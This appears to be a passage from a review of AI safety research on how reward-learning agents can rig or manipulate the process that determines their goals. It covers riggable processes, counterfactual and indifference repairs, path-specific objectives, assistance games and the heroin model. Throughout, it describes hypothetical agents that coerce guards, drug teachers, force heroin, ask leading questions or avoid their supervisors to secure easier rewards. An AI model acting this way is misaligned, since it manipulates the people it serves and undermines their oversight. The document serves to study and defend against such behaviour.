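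Asking the father is better by 1 point in both rows. But the child compares across rows, because the parent it asks determines how it will judge the result. It counts 9 points for asking the mother and judging as a banker, and 1 point for asking the father and judging as a doctor. It therefore asks the mother, and would still do so with any penalty below 9 points. The household robot that went to the cooking lever after it had finished cooking made the same kind of mistake and lost 0.15 points.

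Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy does this relative to another policy if, under every reward function the agent could end up with, its best possible outcome is worse than the other policy's worst. An agent that maximises expected value never does this if its learning process is unriggable. If there are two possible reward functions, for example, the probability of ending up with each one is the same under both policies, so the policy that does better under both reward functions must have the higher expected value.

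They prove that a process is riggable if and only if some *relabelling* of its reward functions makes the agent sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling changes what the labels stand for but leaves the process alone, so the same actions still lead to the same labels. It must also preserve weighted averages, so that a half-and-half mixture of two old reward functions becomes a half-and-half mixture of the two that replace them.

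The proof shows how to construct a case where the agent chooses an action that is worse under every reward function. If a process is riggable, there must be a point where two actions lead to different expected reward functions. For the child, asking the mother leads to "banker" and asking the father leads to "doctor". We can relabel these reward functions so that "banker" gives 1 point for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, while "doctor" gives −1 and 0. The child then gets 1 point by asking the mother and 0 by asking the father, so it asks the mother, although asking the father is one point better under either reward function. This construction doesn't work for an unriggable process, because relabelling leaves it unriggable.

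The theorem proves only that a bad relabelling exists; real reward functions may not resemble it. In the original example, where asking either question carries no penalty, the child sacrifices nothing in this sense. But designers have an agent learn its reward function because they cannot write that function down, so they would struggle to guarantee that the bad cases won't arise.

### Two guards, and a choice of cake or death

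Armstrong's introduction to the 2020 paper shows why making the agent look harder for the truth can backfire. In his example, an AI has to give people whichever they prefer, cake or death, and death is easier to supply. The AI meets the two guards of the old riddle, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth.

One procedure is to find out which guard is truthful and, once certain, to ask that guard and take the answer as final. This procedure is riggable, even though it resembles conscientious research. Suppose the AI is almost sure that the red guard is the truthful one and expects to hear "cake". Its reward function changes only when it hears the answer, not when it can predict the answer, so it has plenty of time to leave without asking, or to take control of the guard and force out the answer "death".

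Another procedure is to immediately ask a guard chosen at random and take the answer as the truth. Armstrong counts this as proper learning. If the guard says "cake", then either the guard is truthful and people prefer cake, or the guard is lying and people prefer death. The AI has ruled out two of the four possibilities, but it has learned nothing about what people want, because a randomly chosen guard says "cake" half the time whether people prefer cake or death. Unriggability prevents the agent from manipulating the learning process, but it doesn't ensure that the process is informative.

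The example goes back to *Cake, or death!*, a 2012 post by Armstrong named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. The agent can make one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death earns a point if it is the right thing to supply. The agent initially considers cake and death equally likely to be right, and it may ask its programmer without penalty. If it does not ask, its best plan is to cause three deaths, which has an expected value of 1.5 points. If it cannot predict the answer, asking has an expected value of 2, the average of 1 and 3, so it asks. But if it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", asking is worth only 1, so it causes the three deaths without asking.

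Armstrong's remedy was a rule of "conservation of expected correctness", under which no action may change the expected probability that a given goal is the right one. This is nearly the same as unriggability, which came eight years later. Armstrong had treated "the agent asks and hears cake", "the agent asks and hears death" and "the agent does not ask" as three separate worlds. A commenter wrote that the problem seemed to go away if each world instead specified what *would* happen under each of the agent's possible strategies. The environments in the 2020 paper do this. BD, for example, specifies what both parents would say, including the parent the child never asks. The uninfluenceable solution is to make the right reward function depend only on the environment.

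### From a workshop paper to unknown environments

Armstrong argued in the 2015 paper on motivated value selection that the problem is fully solvable for agents that hold probabilities over goals, though nobody yet knew how to build a general agent of that type. *Cake or Death toy model for corrigibility*, from June 2016, lets the agent choose whom to ask, as the child can. There are 100 people called Happy Harry, who will say "cake", and one Gory Gertrude, who will say "death". The agent also controls the upbringing of the next 1,000 people and can make any number of them Harrys or Gertrudes before it asks its question. Even if a rule forced it to ask someone at random, it could raise the chance of hearing "death" from about 1% to about 91% by making all 1,000 Gertrudes. Random choice therefore stops the agent from influencing the answer only if the agent cannot change who is available to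 ask.

Armstrong and Leike wrote *Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for a workshop on reliable machine learning at the 2016 NIPS conference in Barcelona. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) says the paper studies the incentives of an agent that learns about its reward function while maximising reward, and suggests some ways to reduce the agent's incentive to manipulate the learning process.

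An agent could avoid the workshop paper's problem by choosing each action by its current estimate of the reward and updating the estimate only afterwards. A reader suggested this in a comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, finding it strange that the agent knows in advance how its own actions will change its reward function. The 2017 Atari system seems to have worked this way. But an agent that foresees its own updates and still scores its plans by its current estimate has the same problem as the delivery robot that takes a detour.

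Armstrong's definitions changed a good deal before 2020. His June 2017 post starts from a single *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard model with fixed rules in which the agent cannot see everything about its situation. In the basic case, the agent is unsure of its reward function only because it is unsure of the process's hidden starting state. The 2020 paper drops hidden states and lets the environment be any rule that takes the whole history so far as input. The agent needs only a prior over such rules.

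Allowing for several possible environments adds less power than it seems to when a task has a limited number of steps, because one can always treat the environment's identity as one more hidden feature of the starting state. It is still useful because it separates the learning rule from the agent's beliefs about the world. This separation makes clear that the same rule can be uninfluenceable, unriggable but still influenceable, or riggable, depending on what the agent believes.

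It also means that the guarantee is only as reliable as those beliefs. If a child wrongly believes that its parents agree, its learning process is uninfluenceable from its own point of view, and it has no reason to prefer asking one parent over the other. But its career will still depend on which one it asks. A comment on Armstrong's introduction to the paper makes the related point that if people can clearly influence the reward function, an agent whose prior rules this out must hold some odd beliefs about its environment, and may act unsafely or wastefully because of them.

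The same commenter thinks the approach is probably a dead end and gives a counterexample. Suppose the reward function counts how often the agent's human teacher smiles, and the learning process gives this reward function probability 1 whatever happens. The process is uninfluenceable because there is nothing left to learn, but the agent still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher into smiling. This is a fair objection to the name "uninfluenceable", which suggests that the agent will leave the teacher alone. The property Armstrong and colleagues defined only prevents the agent from choosing which reward function it ends up with. The agent can still manipulate people if that reward function gives it a reason to. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli later extended the worry to groups of agents, which may have incentives to manipulate one another's reward functions to change how the others behave.

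To make a learning process uninfluenceable, the designers would also have to settle a great deal in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can affect whether and how they modify it. They propose defining the reward function by what a parent would have said if the agent had followed some default policy. This removes the agent's influence, but the designers have to choose that policy well.

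## The career-advice gridworld: trained agents and a counterfactual repair

Armstrong and colleagues explain their repair with an envelope. Suppose designers tell a new agent to maximise the reward function that someone wrote and put in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can only read it, so its learning process is uninfluenceable. If the designers instead refer to a note that someone will put there in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. The repair refers to the note that someone *would have* written in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but that gives it no information about the counterfactual one.

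The same move works for any learning process. The designers choose a *default policy* D. For each possible environment E, they work out what the original process would have concluded if the agent had followed D:

P(R given E) = Σ P(h given D and E) · P(R given h), summed over all complete histories h.

The agent's actual policy appears nowhere on the right-hand side, so the repaired process is uninfluenceable.

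If the child's default policy is to ask the mother, banking is right in BB and BD, and medicine is right in DB and DD. The father's answer becomes evidence of what the mother would have said. *Learning and manipulating learning* compares the repair, in the riddle of the two guards, to following the answer the truthful guard would have given if the AI had asked immediately.

### Training the child

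Armstrong and colleagues turned the career example into a gridworld four squares wide and three high, and trained agents in it.

| | Money | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Father** | **Agent starts here** | | **Mother** |
| | Stethoscope | | |

The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer determines its reward function. Until then, it gives each career a probability of 50%. The banker's reward function gives 10 points for reaching the money, and the doctor's gives 1 point for reaching the stethoscope. Both subtract 0.1 for every turn. An episode lasts at most ten steps and ends early if the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall.

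The agents used Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually earn in each situation. After every move, it shifts the estimate for that action towards the reward just received plus the highest estimate for any action in the next situation. There are 36 situations, each combining one of the twelve squares with one of three beliefs (banker, doctor or undecided). With an exploration rate of 0.1, the agents tried a random action about a tenth of the time. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up and averaged the results.

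The experiment compared a standard agent, which uses the child's original rule, with a counterfactual agent, which uses the repaired one. The default policy was to go east three times, which leads to the mother and then into the wall, so the correct reward function is the one the mother would name. That reward function also determines the true values below.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent, nominal value | Standard agent, true value | Counterfactual agent |
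|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", both agents end up with the money. The counterfactual agent goes straight north and earns 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The standard agent asks the mother first, even though she always gives the same answer, because its rule makes banking certain only after it has heard her say "banker". Without asking, it would count only half of the money's 10 points, and going north would be worth 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. So it walks two squares east, two back and one north, and earns 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. The trained agent therefore sacrifices reward with certainty, since going straight to the money is better by 0.4 points under either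 reward function.

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent asks neither. Asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope takes three turns and is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, while staying undecided and going north to the money has a nominal value of 4.9. But medicine is the right career, so the money is worth nothing and the agent ends up with −0.1, the penalty for its move. The counterfactual agent goes south to the stethoscope and gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

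When all four combinations are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. This takes three turns and earns a nominal reward of 9.7 or 0.7, an average of 5.2. The counterfactual agent asks the mother, which takes five turns and earns 9.5 or 0.5, an average of 5.0. The father agrees with the mother half the time, and in those cases the standard agent's true reward also averages 5.2. The rest of the time it fetches the wrong object and loses 0.3, so its true average overall is 2.45.

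Both agents learned slowly in this setting. The repair removes the counterfactual agent's incentive to steer the answer, but asking still has to be worth the extra turns. The agent only narrowly prefers to ask, since taking the money without asking would earn it 4.9 on average, just 0.1 less. If the penalty per turn were more than 0.125 points, it would do better not to ask.

When the parents always agree, the father's answer reveals the mother's. Both agents ask him and earn 5.2.

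Anyone can work out these values by hand, but the training shows that an agent can learn to avoid its supervisor without predicting an unwelcome answer and planning around it. The agent that stayed away from both parents learned to go north because the training counted reward by whatever reward function the agent held at the time, and going north while undecided earned more.

### Choosing the default policy

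The counterfactual repair stops the agent from choosing which parent is right, but the designers then make that choice when they set the default policy. In this experiment the default policy visits the mother, so she is right. If it visited the father instead, the counterfactual agent would fetch the stethoscope and earn 0.9 when the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The standard agent would behave as before, but the true value of its trip to the mother and the money would fall from 9.5 to −0.5. When all four combinations are equally likely, the standard agent's true value would rise from 2.45 to 5.2, because the parent it finds convenient would also be the right one.

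Doing nothing would be a useless default in the gridworld, though it looks neutral and works for the envelope, where people would write the note without being asked. An agent that asks neither parent stays undecided in every environment, so the repaired process would too. The agent would then go straight for the money every time, whatever its parents told it.

A default policy does not have to be a good way to behave, because nobody has to carry it out. Going to the mother and then into the wall would lose 0.3 points, but it still works as a definition of the right career.

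In an appendix, Armstrong and colleagues give an algebraic repair that also starts from a default policy. Whenever an action would shift the expected reward function, the repair adds a correction that shifts it back. Suppose the default is to ask the mother, who always says "banker", while the father is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". Asking the father would change the expected reward function from fully banker to half banker and half doctor, so the correction adds half of the banker's reward function and subtracts half of the doctor's, whatever he says. If he says "doctor", the child ends up with an even mixture of the two. The process is now unriggable, but if he says "banker", the child ends up with 3/2 of the banker's reward function and −1/2 of the doctor's, the same odd mixture that the uninfluenceable version of the child's process attached to BB.

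### Knowing the answer to a question nobody asked

The counterfactual agent in the gridworld could easily find out what the mother would have said by asking her. But an agent that someone has turned on can never observe the note that people would have written if it had stayed off, so it has to infer the contents from other evidence. A commenter on *Simplified explanation of stratification*, a post about an equivalent design, points out that the agent must therefore already know something about how the evidence relates to the right answer when the agent takes no action.

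Two models of the world can also agree about everything the agent could observe but disagree about the counterfactual. Suppose the child may ask only one question, asks the father, and hears "banker". If the parents make up their minds independently, the child has learned nothing about what the mother would have said. But if a ghost answers through whichever parent the child asks, the mother would certainly have said "banker" too. Each answer comes up half the time under both models, so no amount of asking can tell the child which one is correct. The result of the repaired process therefore depends on which model the child started with.

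*Optimisation in manipulating humans* concedes that it is not fully clear how to define counterfactual preferences for real people, and suggests looking for signs of effort instead. If an AI is manipulating someone, a small change in the AI's initial values should produce a large change in the person's final values. In an honest process, the person's final values should not depend sensitively on the AI's initial values. This test would not detect an agent that accidentally nudged everybody in the same direction.

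The repair also means that people can't safely change the process at run time, though designers usually want that control, because allowing such changes would almost certainly make the process riggable again. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be "almost unriggable" and still easy to specify and change.

### A fixed reward for smiles

Koen Holtman, a computing scientist and systems architect, objected in a comment that even a perfect counterfactual learner could have a reward function that makes it manipulate people, like the agent that drugs its teacher to get smiles. I attribute the comment to Holtman because it refers to two papers as the commenter's own, and he wrote both. The example applies to the repaired child too. If the mother would have said "make me smile" under the default policy, nothing the child does can change its reward function, but it can still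 drug her to make her smile.

Armstrong and colleagues say in a footnote that they study whether a learning process is bad, not whether the agent's reward function or behaviour is flawed. The agent that seeks smiles is therefore not a counterexample to their theorems.

Holtman attributes the problem to the teacher's mind, which the agent can still use to get reward. The comment recommends models that separate the teacher's mind from the rest of the environment. It also recommends looking first for useful constraints on the real environment, and turning to the agent's prior beliefs only if the environment doesn't satisfy those constraints.

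### Making the agent indifferent

This advice leads back to the older idea of leaving the supervisor's decision open but giving the agent no stake in it. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI then has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. An indifferent AI would have no such reason. In 2015, Armstrong extended the idea to an agent that learns its values without any motive to manipulate the learning process.

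Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, work through several versions with a robot at a concert venue. The robot gives wristbands at the door to people old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. Half of the customers are old enough, and a customer's appearance correctly indicates whether they are two times out of three. The robot loses 1 point if it asks for ID. A human has a 1% chance of checking the customer afterwards, and if the robot made a mistake, the human corrects it and the robot loses 1 point. At the bar, the robot earns 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

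If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, its expected score is 1/2 − 1/300, or about 0.497 points per customer. If it gives one to everybody, a human catches 1 customer in 200, which loses the robot a point and a sale, and each of the other 199 buys a drink. That averages 0.99 points per customer, so the robot gives wristbands to teenagers.

The counterfactual repair makes the reward for a drink depend on whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot checked everybody's ID. Only adults would have one, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. However, a wristband no longer authorizes a drink. If a manager gave one to a customer, the robot would treat it at most as a clue to the customer's age. Armstrong and O'Rourke say this method is no use if people want actual control over the agent.

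Another version counts drinks only for customers whose ID a human has checked. The robot gains a point for an adult and loses one for a minor. It cannot affect who gets checked, and when it hands out a wristband it does not know whether a check will follow, so it does best to treat every customer as one of the 1% who will be checked. In general, an agent built this way follows the humans' real decision once it is certain, but has no reason to influence it beforehand.

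Another option is to compensate the robot for changing jobs. When it moves from the door to the bar, it receives a correction equal to what it could still have earned under its old reward function, minus what it now expects to earn under the new one. Extra wristbands raise its expected earnings at the bar and lower the correction by the same amount, so it has no reason to hand them out. Once at the bar, it serves whoever has a wristband. But the robot would lose nothing by deleting the correction, so Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest cancelling slightly less than the full amount, which gives it a small reason to keep the mechanism.

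*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) builds a similar agent in a different way. The agent models a world designed to differ from the real one, finds the best action in that world, and performs it in the real one. In one design, people can keep improving the reward function through a terminal. The agent plans as if the current reward function will stay in force, so it sees no benefit in interfering with the terminal. Holtman describes this agent as equivalent to ones built with Armstrong's indifference methods.

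People can therefore modify an agent at run time without giving it a motive to manipulate them. But like the short-sighted delivery robot, an agent that neither gains nor loses from corrections will not make an effort to get them. Armstrong and O'Rourke hoped that later research would produce agents that actively help people improve their rewards.

### Earning reward without using the supervisor

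*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) makes the most general of these proposals. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their agent values an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under a default action, so any reward the agent could get only by changing the delicate part does not count. They treat the repair of Armstrong and colleagues as a special case in which the delicate part is the reward function.

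They demonstrate the idea with an agent that wants an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. An agent that values the short way as if the person were still on the path has nothing to gain by pushing, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short way, responding to a change it had no motive to cause.

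A simulated recommendation system was a harder test. Ten types of user saw ten types of article, became more interested in whatever they saw, and used the service more if they liked it. Each click earned the system a point. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but let the system build loyalty. They tried three ways of setting the preferences used for scoring: keeping them at their starting values, assuming a simple rule for how they drift, and simulating how they would change under random recommendations. All three slowed the change in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Simulating random recommendations worked marginally better than the other two.

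Preferences still drifted, though, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were completely random. The method removes the incentive to influence people, so it keeps them safe only if influence without an incentive is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition *stability* and say that the earlier proposals also depend on it without acknowledging it. Armstrong and Gorman (2021) had raised a related problem in *Counterfactual control incentives*. If the articles a user finds most interesting would also radicalise that user, a system that optimises only for clicks will behave much like one that optimises for radicalisation.

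The method suggests answering the smiling objection by treating the teacher's mind as delicate. A drugged smile would then earn no reward, but neither would a smile at a job well done, because both depend on a change in the teacher's mind. The designers would have to decide which changes the agent may cause, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision. They also note that when effects are spread over more than one step, experiments alone cannot determine how much reward passed through the delicate part, so the designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

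*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models preferences that change over time, partly because of the AI, instead of assuming one fixed set to protect. It shows that training methods which ignore these changes can implicitly reward a system for influencing its users in ways they may not want. Limiting how far ahead the system optimises helps somewhat. The paper also compares eight definitions of alignment for such a system and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious.

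## Assistance games: whether a cooperative learner can bias what it learns

An indifferent agent does not resist correction, but it has no reason to seek it. In an *assistance game*, the agent does have a reason, because it scores better when it understands its supervisor better. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the game its best-known form, and many people still call such games CIRL.

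*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher's retrospective, describes a cruder plan that was circulating at the time, which was to run inverse reinforcement learning on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, then train an AI to maximise the resulting reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in learning a reward function by watching people. First, a robot that adopts the reward function of someone making their morning coffee will try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for the person. Second, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person is just making coffee efficiently, but they would teach the robot more by explaining the steps and pointing out where the spare coffee is.

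### One reward function, known to one player

An assistance game has two players, the supervisor and the agent, who act in the same environment. The game starts with a state and a reward function drawn at random from a prior that both players know. Only the supervisor learns which reward function was drawn. At each step, both players act and see what the other did. Both are scored by the same reward function, so the agent has to work out what it is from the supervisor's behaviour.

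In the rug room, this is enough to make the agent ask, wait and defer. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the supervisor minds about the rug, knowing the answer first raises its expected score from 6.5 to 7, as in the coin example, so it will ask if asking lowers its score by less than half a point. If the supervisor is about to walk in and say something anyway, the agent will wait, as long as the delay loses it less than half a point. If the supervisor calls out "not over the rug" as the agent sets off, it will go round without having been programmed to obey, because the call is evidence that crossing is worth 5 and going round is worth 6.

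How far the agent defers depends on its model of the supervisor. Crossing is the better choice whenever the agent thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the supervisor doesn't mind. If it put that chance at 50% before hearing the call, it will ignore the call only if it thinks the supervisor says the wrong thing more than a third of the time. If it started at 90%, it will ignore the call if it thinks the supervisor is wrong more than 1 time in 19.

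The supervisor has a reason to teach, too. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the supervisor makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each while the agent watches. The agent then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and only the supervisor knows θ, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose θ is 0.49.

| The supervisor makes | Worth | The agent then makes | Worth | Total |
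|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

A supervisor working alone would make two staples. But the agent would infer a clear preference for staples from this, so the supervisor does better by making one of each, which gives up 0.02 points but shows that they have almost no preference. The best policy is to make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, while an expert working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, demonstrations designed to teach also gave the agent a better estimate of the reward function than expert demonstrations did.

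Teaching works only if the agent knows that the supervisor is teaching. If the supervisor chooses one of each, the agent should infer a preference of exactly 0.5 from an expert but only somewhere near 0.5 from a teacher. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) argues more generally that what an agent learns from one action depends on the human's entire policy, including what they would have done with other preferences. In some versions of the game, the supervisor can't teach. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the supervisor's preferences and random noise together determine the message the agent receives, so the supervisor can't choose a more helpful one.

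The agent can also improve the evidence. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, describe an agent that unlocks doors in a maze for a partner whose destination it doesn't know. The partner sees which doors are open and picks a path, so each layout reveals something different about where they want to go. If the agent could create any environment, there would always be one in which the partner's best behaviour reveals the whole reward function, up to scale and an added constant. But the agent would generally need to know the reward function already to find that environment. Still, the mazes show that an agent can strongly influence the evidence and use that influence only to learn faster.

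### Shah's argument that the best player cannot rig

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, argued that an agent that plays an assistance game optimally never uses this influence to steer itself towards a convenient reward function. His argument, made in the discussion below Armstrong's post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, starts from a design that does go wrong.

That design has two parts. An estimator watches the supervisor, updates its beliefs by a fixed rule, and at the end outputs the expected reward of everything that happened. An actor with an accurate model of the world chooses actions to maximise this output. If the actor knows that an action will fool the estimator, it will take that action. Shah accepted that the best policy for such an actor is to rig the estimator, but asked why anyone would build a smart system to maximise the output of a dumb one.

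In an assistance game, chance picks the reward function before play begins, and the agent has no separate estimator; it uses the same model to predict the supervisor's behaviour and to interpret it. Its beliefs therefore obey conservation of expected evidence, which means that under any policy, the average of the beliefs it expects to end up with must equal its prior. An agent that expected its own actions to shift its beliefs, on average, towards an easy reward function would violate the rules of probability, and according to Shah, a policy that depends on such a shift can't be optimal.

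To see the difference in the rug room, suppose the supervisor answers an honest question truthfully but always answers a leading question with "I don't mind". The table gives the points each design expects from asking each question.

| Design | Honest question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Actor with a separate estimator that takes replies literally | 7 | 8 |
| Single agent that knows how leading questions work | 7 | 6.5 |
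| Single agent that wrongly believes every reply is truthful | 7 | 7 |

The single agent with the right model knows that a reply it would have received anyway tells it nothing, so it prefers the honest question. The one with the wrong model might happen to ask the leading question, hear "I don't mind" and cross, which is actually worth only 6.5 on average, but it has no motive to choose that question. Shah's example is an agent that wrongly models people as noisily rational. It might give someone heroin to find out whether they like it, see them ask for more, and then supply them with a lot of it, but it would not give them heroin *in order to* make them ask for more.

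In the 2016 discussion about home and office delivery, Christiano had already argued that an AI won't be misled by what people say if it recognises its effect on their words, and won't try to influence their words if it doesn't. He could not construct a Bayesian agent that would try to influence what people say and then be misled by it.

### A drug that creates its own demand

Armstrong's answer in effect describes the agent in between, which believes every reply is truthful but keeps learning about people. It learns that this supervisor would say "I mind" to an honest question and "I don't mind" to a leading one. It can't conclude that leading questions distort the reply, because its model rules that out. The only reward functions left are those that make both replies true, such as "the supervisor minds if asked honestly and doesn't mind if asked leadingly". Under that reward function, asking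 an honest question and then going round the rug is worth 6, while asking a leading question and then crossing the rug is worth 8. The agent therefore follows Bayes' rule throughout and still chooses the leading question.

In Armstrong's view, preferences are not plain facts about the world, so an agent can learn them only by assuming a *bridging law* that links behaviour to preference. Assistance games usually assume that the human knows their own reward function and pursues it rationally, or nearly so. Armstrong thinks even the "nearly" version is false. It would be true to say that people have an imperfect idea of their own preferences and pursue them with various biases, but an agent can't use that assumption until someone specifies the imperfections and biases. The law must also specify who counts as the human, or the agent could legitimately satisfy them by performing brain surgery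 on them. Armstrong concludes that a prior over preferences is of little use by itself, because almost the whole problem is how to update it.

The best-known illustration is a small model from Armstrong's earlier *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward*. The AI can either force heroin on a human or leave them alone. The human then behaves in one of five ways, ranging from strongly seeking heroin, through indifference, to strongly avoiding it. The AI assumes that this behaviour always reflects what the human wants. It also allows for preferences that depend on what the AI did, such as "wants heroin if injected, wants to avoid it otherwise".

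At first the AI assigns a probability of 45% to "avoid" and 45% to "strongly avoid", so it is at least 90% sure that heroin is bad for the human. Injecting the human would score −1 or −2 in those cases, so the AI leaves them alone. Then it learns that someone it injects will desperately seek more heroin, while someone it leaves alone will moderately avoid it. The only candidate preference that fits both facts is a strong preference for heroin after an injection and a mild preference to avoid it otherwise. Satisfying the strong preference scores 2 and satisfying the mild one scores 1, so the AI injects the human.

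The AI has become better at predicting people and has behaved worse as a result. It does not consider what it did manipulation, because it treats the human's preference as a historical fact that was always conditional on the injection. Under a correct bridging law, the injection overwrites what the human wanted, so their later craving is not evidence of that original preference. The AI cannot discover this by watching more people, since a complicated enough preference will explain anything they do.

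A commenter objected that the human never chooses whether the AI injects them, so their behaviour can't show how much better or worse off the injection makes them. Subtracting 10 points from every outcome in which the AI forces the drug leaves the preference's predictions about behaviour unchanged, but the injection now counts for −8. Whether the AI injects anyone therefore depends on its prior. The commenter also asked why desperate searching should be evidence of high reward with heroin rather than misery without it. Armstrong agreed that the reward functions need to be put on a common scale before being compared, and wondered whether one procedure could do this within a conditional preference as well as between separate ones. The objection is good but hardly reassuring, because it leaves the decision to whatever scale the designers built in.

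Designers also can't simply ban conditional preferences, because ordinary people have them. Armstrong points out that people want food when they are hungry and not when they are full, and that a patient may want an operation only if they have consented to it. An AI that knew the operation would help might then work hard to get that consent. Changes of taste raise a similar problem. Suppose a person dislikes the thought of strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. Armstrong is happy for an AI to argue mildly for the strawberries, but would not want it to force heroin on anyone or to prevent people's tastes from ever changing. A very persuasive AI might see little difference between arguing and forcing, so the bridging law has to include the designers' own judgement about where arguing becomes forcing.

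By the end the two were closer than they had seemed. Shah had meant only that the best policy in an assistance game won't rig the learning process *relative to the game's own prior*, not that writing down such a game makes a system safe. If the prior and the update rule are bad, the agent will behave badly for other reasons. Shah agreed that updating as if people were rational is probably unsafe, and said that assistance games don't come close to handling people who acquire new preferences. Armstrong admitted to having misread the original point, and agreed that there is no rigging if the prior concerns things the AI can't influence. But many set-ups only appear to meet that condition. For example, a learning process that starts with even odds on cake and death and updates on whatever the programmer says would be entirely riggable.

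The two failures need different fixes. An actor that fools its estimator needs a different objective, while the AI in the heroin model already has the objective that Shah recommends and needs a better theory of people. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) took a step toward such a theory by dropping the assumption that people know what they want. Its robot helps someone who is still learning by trial and error which options they like.

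### Settling in the wrong state

The link between behaviour and preference can also fail in the agent's sensors. Tom Everitt's *CIRL Wireheading* (2017) gives a two-state example, worked out with Krakovna. *Wireheading* here means ending up in a state where the reward the agent observes differs from the true reward.

The agent can go to state 1, go to state 2, or let the supervisor decide. The supervisor prefers state 1. In state 1 both of the supervisor's actions have the same effect, so the agent learns nothing from seeing which one the supervisor picks. In state 2 the supervisor picks the action meant to return to state 1, but the agent's observations there are corrupt, so it sees the other action. A preference for state 2 best explains what the agent sees. After letting the supervisor decide for a while, the agent moves to state 2 and stays there.

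More evidence makes this worse. Suppose the agent starts with even odds and assumes that the supervisor picks the action that suits them nine times out of ten. One misread action makes it 90% sure that the supervisor prefers state 2, and another makes it about 99% sure. Everitt considers having the agent trust an estimate only when several sources support it, but a cluster of corrupt states that agree with one another would defeat this check.

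One reader attributed the problem in the example to the agent being able to go to state 2 when the supervisor can't. Everitt replied that the move could also happen by chance, as long as the agent can then stay in state 2. The example depends on the supervisor's actions in state 1 revealing nothing about state 2.

Armstrong regretted that the example needed a sensor error and suggested a human error instead. The supervisor might act against their own preferences in state 2, or a programmer might have left a simple automated system there that always presses the wrong button. The agent doesn't deeply understand the difference between a person and such a system. Everitt agreed that a supervisor influenced by drugs or propaganda would fit much the same model, but wanted an example that didn't require an irrational human. Sensor misreadings are plausible enough, since people can construct inputs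 that fool neural networks.

This agent doesn't know that state 2 is corrupt, so it can't foresee which way its beliefs will move. Conservation of expected evidence therefore holds from its own point of view, and it isn't rigging anything. The supervisor is still stuck in state 2, because the agent fails in the way Shah had conceded an agent with the wrong model would.

### Building houses with an assistant

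Shah and colleagues argued for assistance games in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Shah said on the podcast TalkRL that the models were not new and that the aim was to explain why they were so attractive compared with a system in which one module works out what people want and another tries to do it. In an assistance game, the best solution involves teaching and learning even though neither is an explicit goal. The paper also showed that if the supervisor's policy is fixed, finding the agent's best response is a single-agent planning problem with hidden information.

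Assistance games are hard to solve, and for years researchers tried them only on small gridworlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) applied them to the block-building game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, following a plan that the assistant can't see. The person and the assistant both gain a point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and both lose a point for each mistake.

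An assistant trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. In one attempted fix, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the person from building so it could place the blocks instead.

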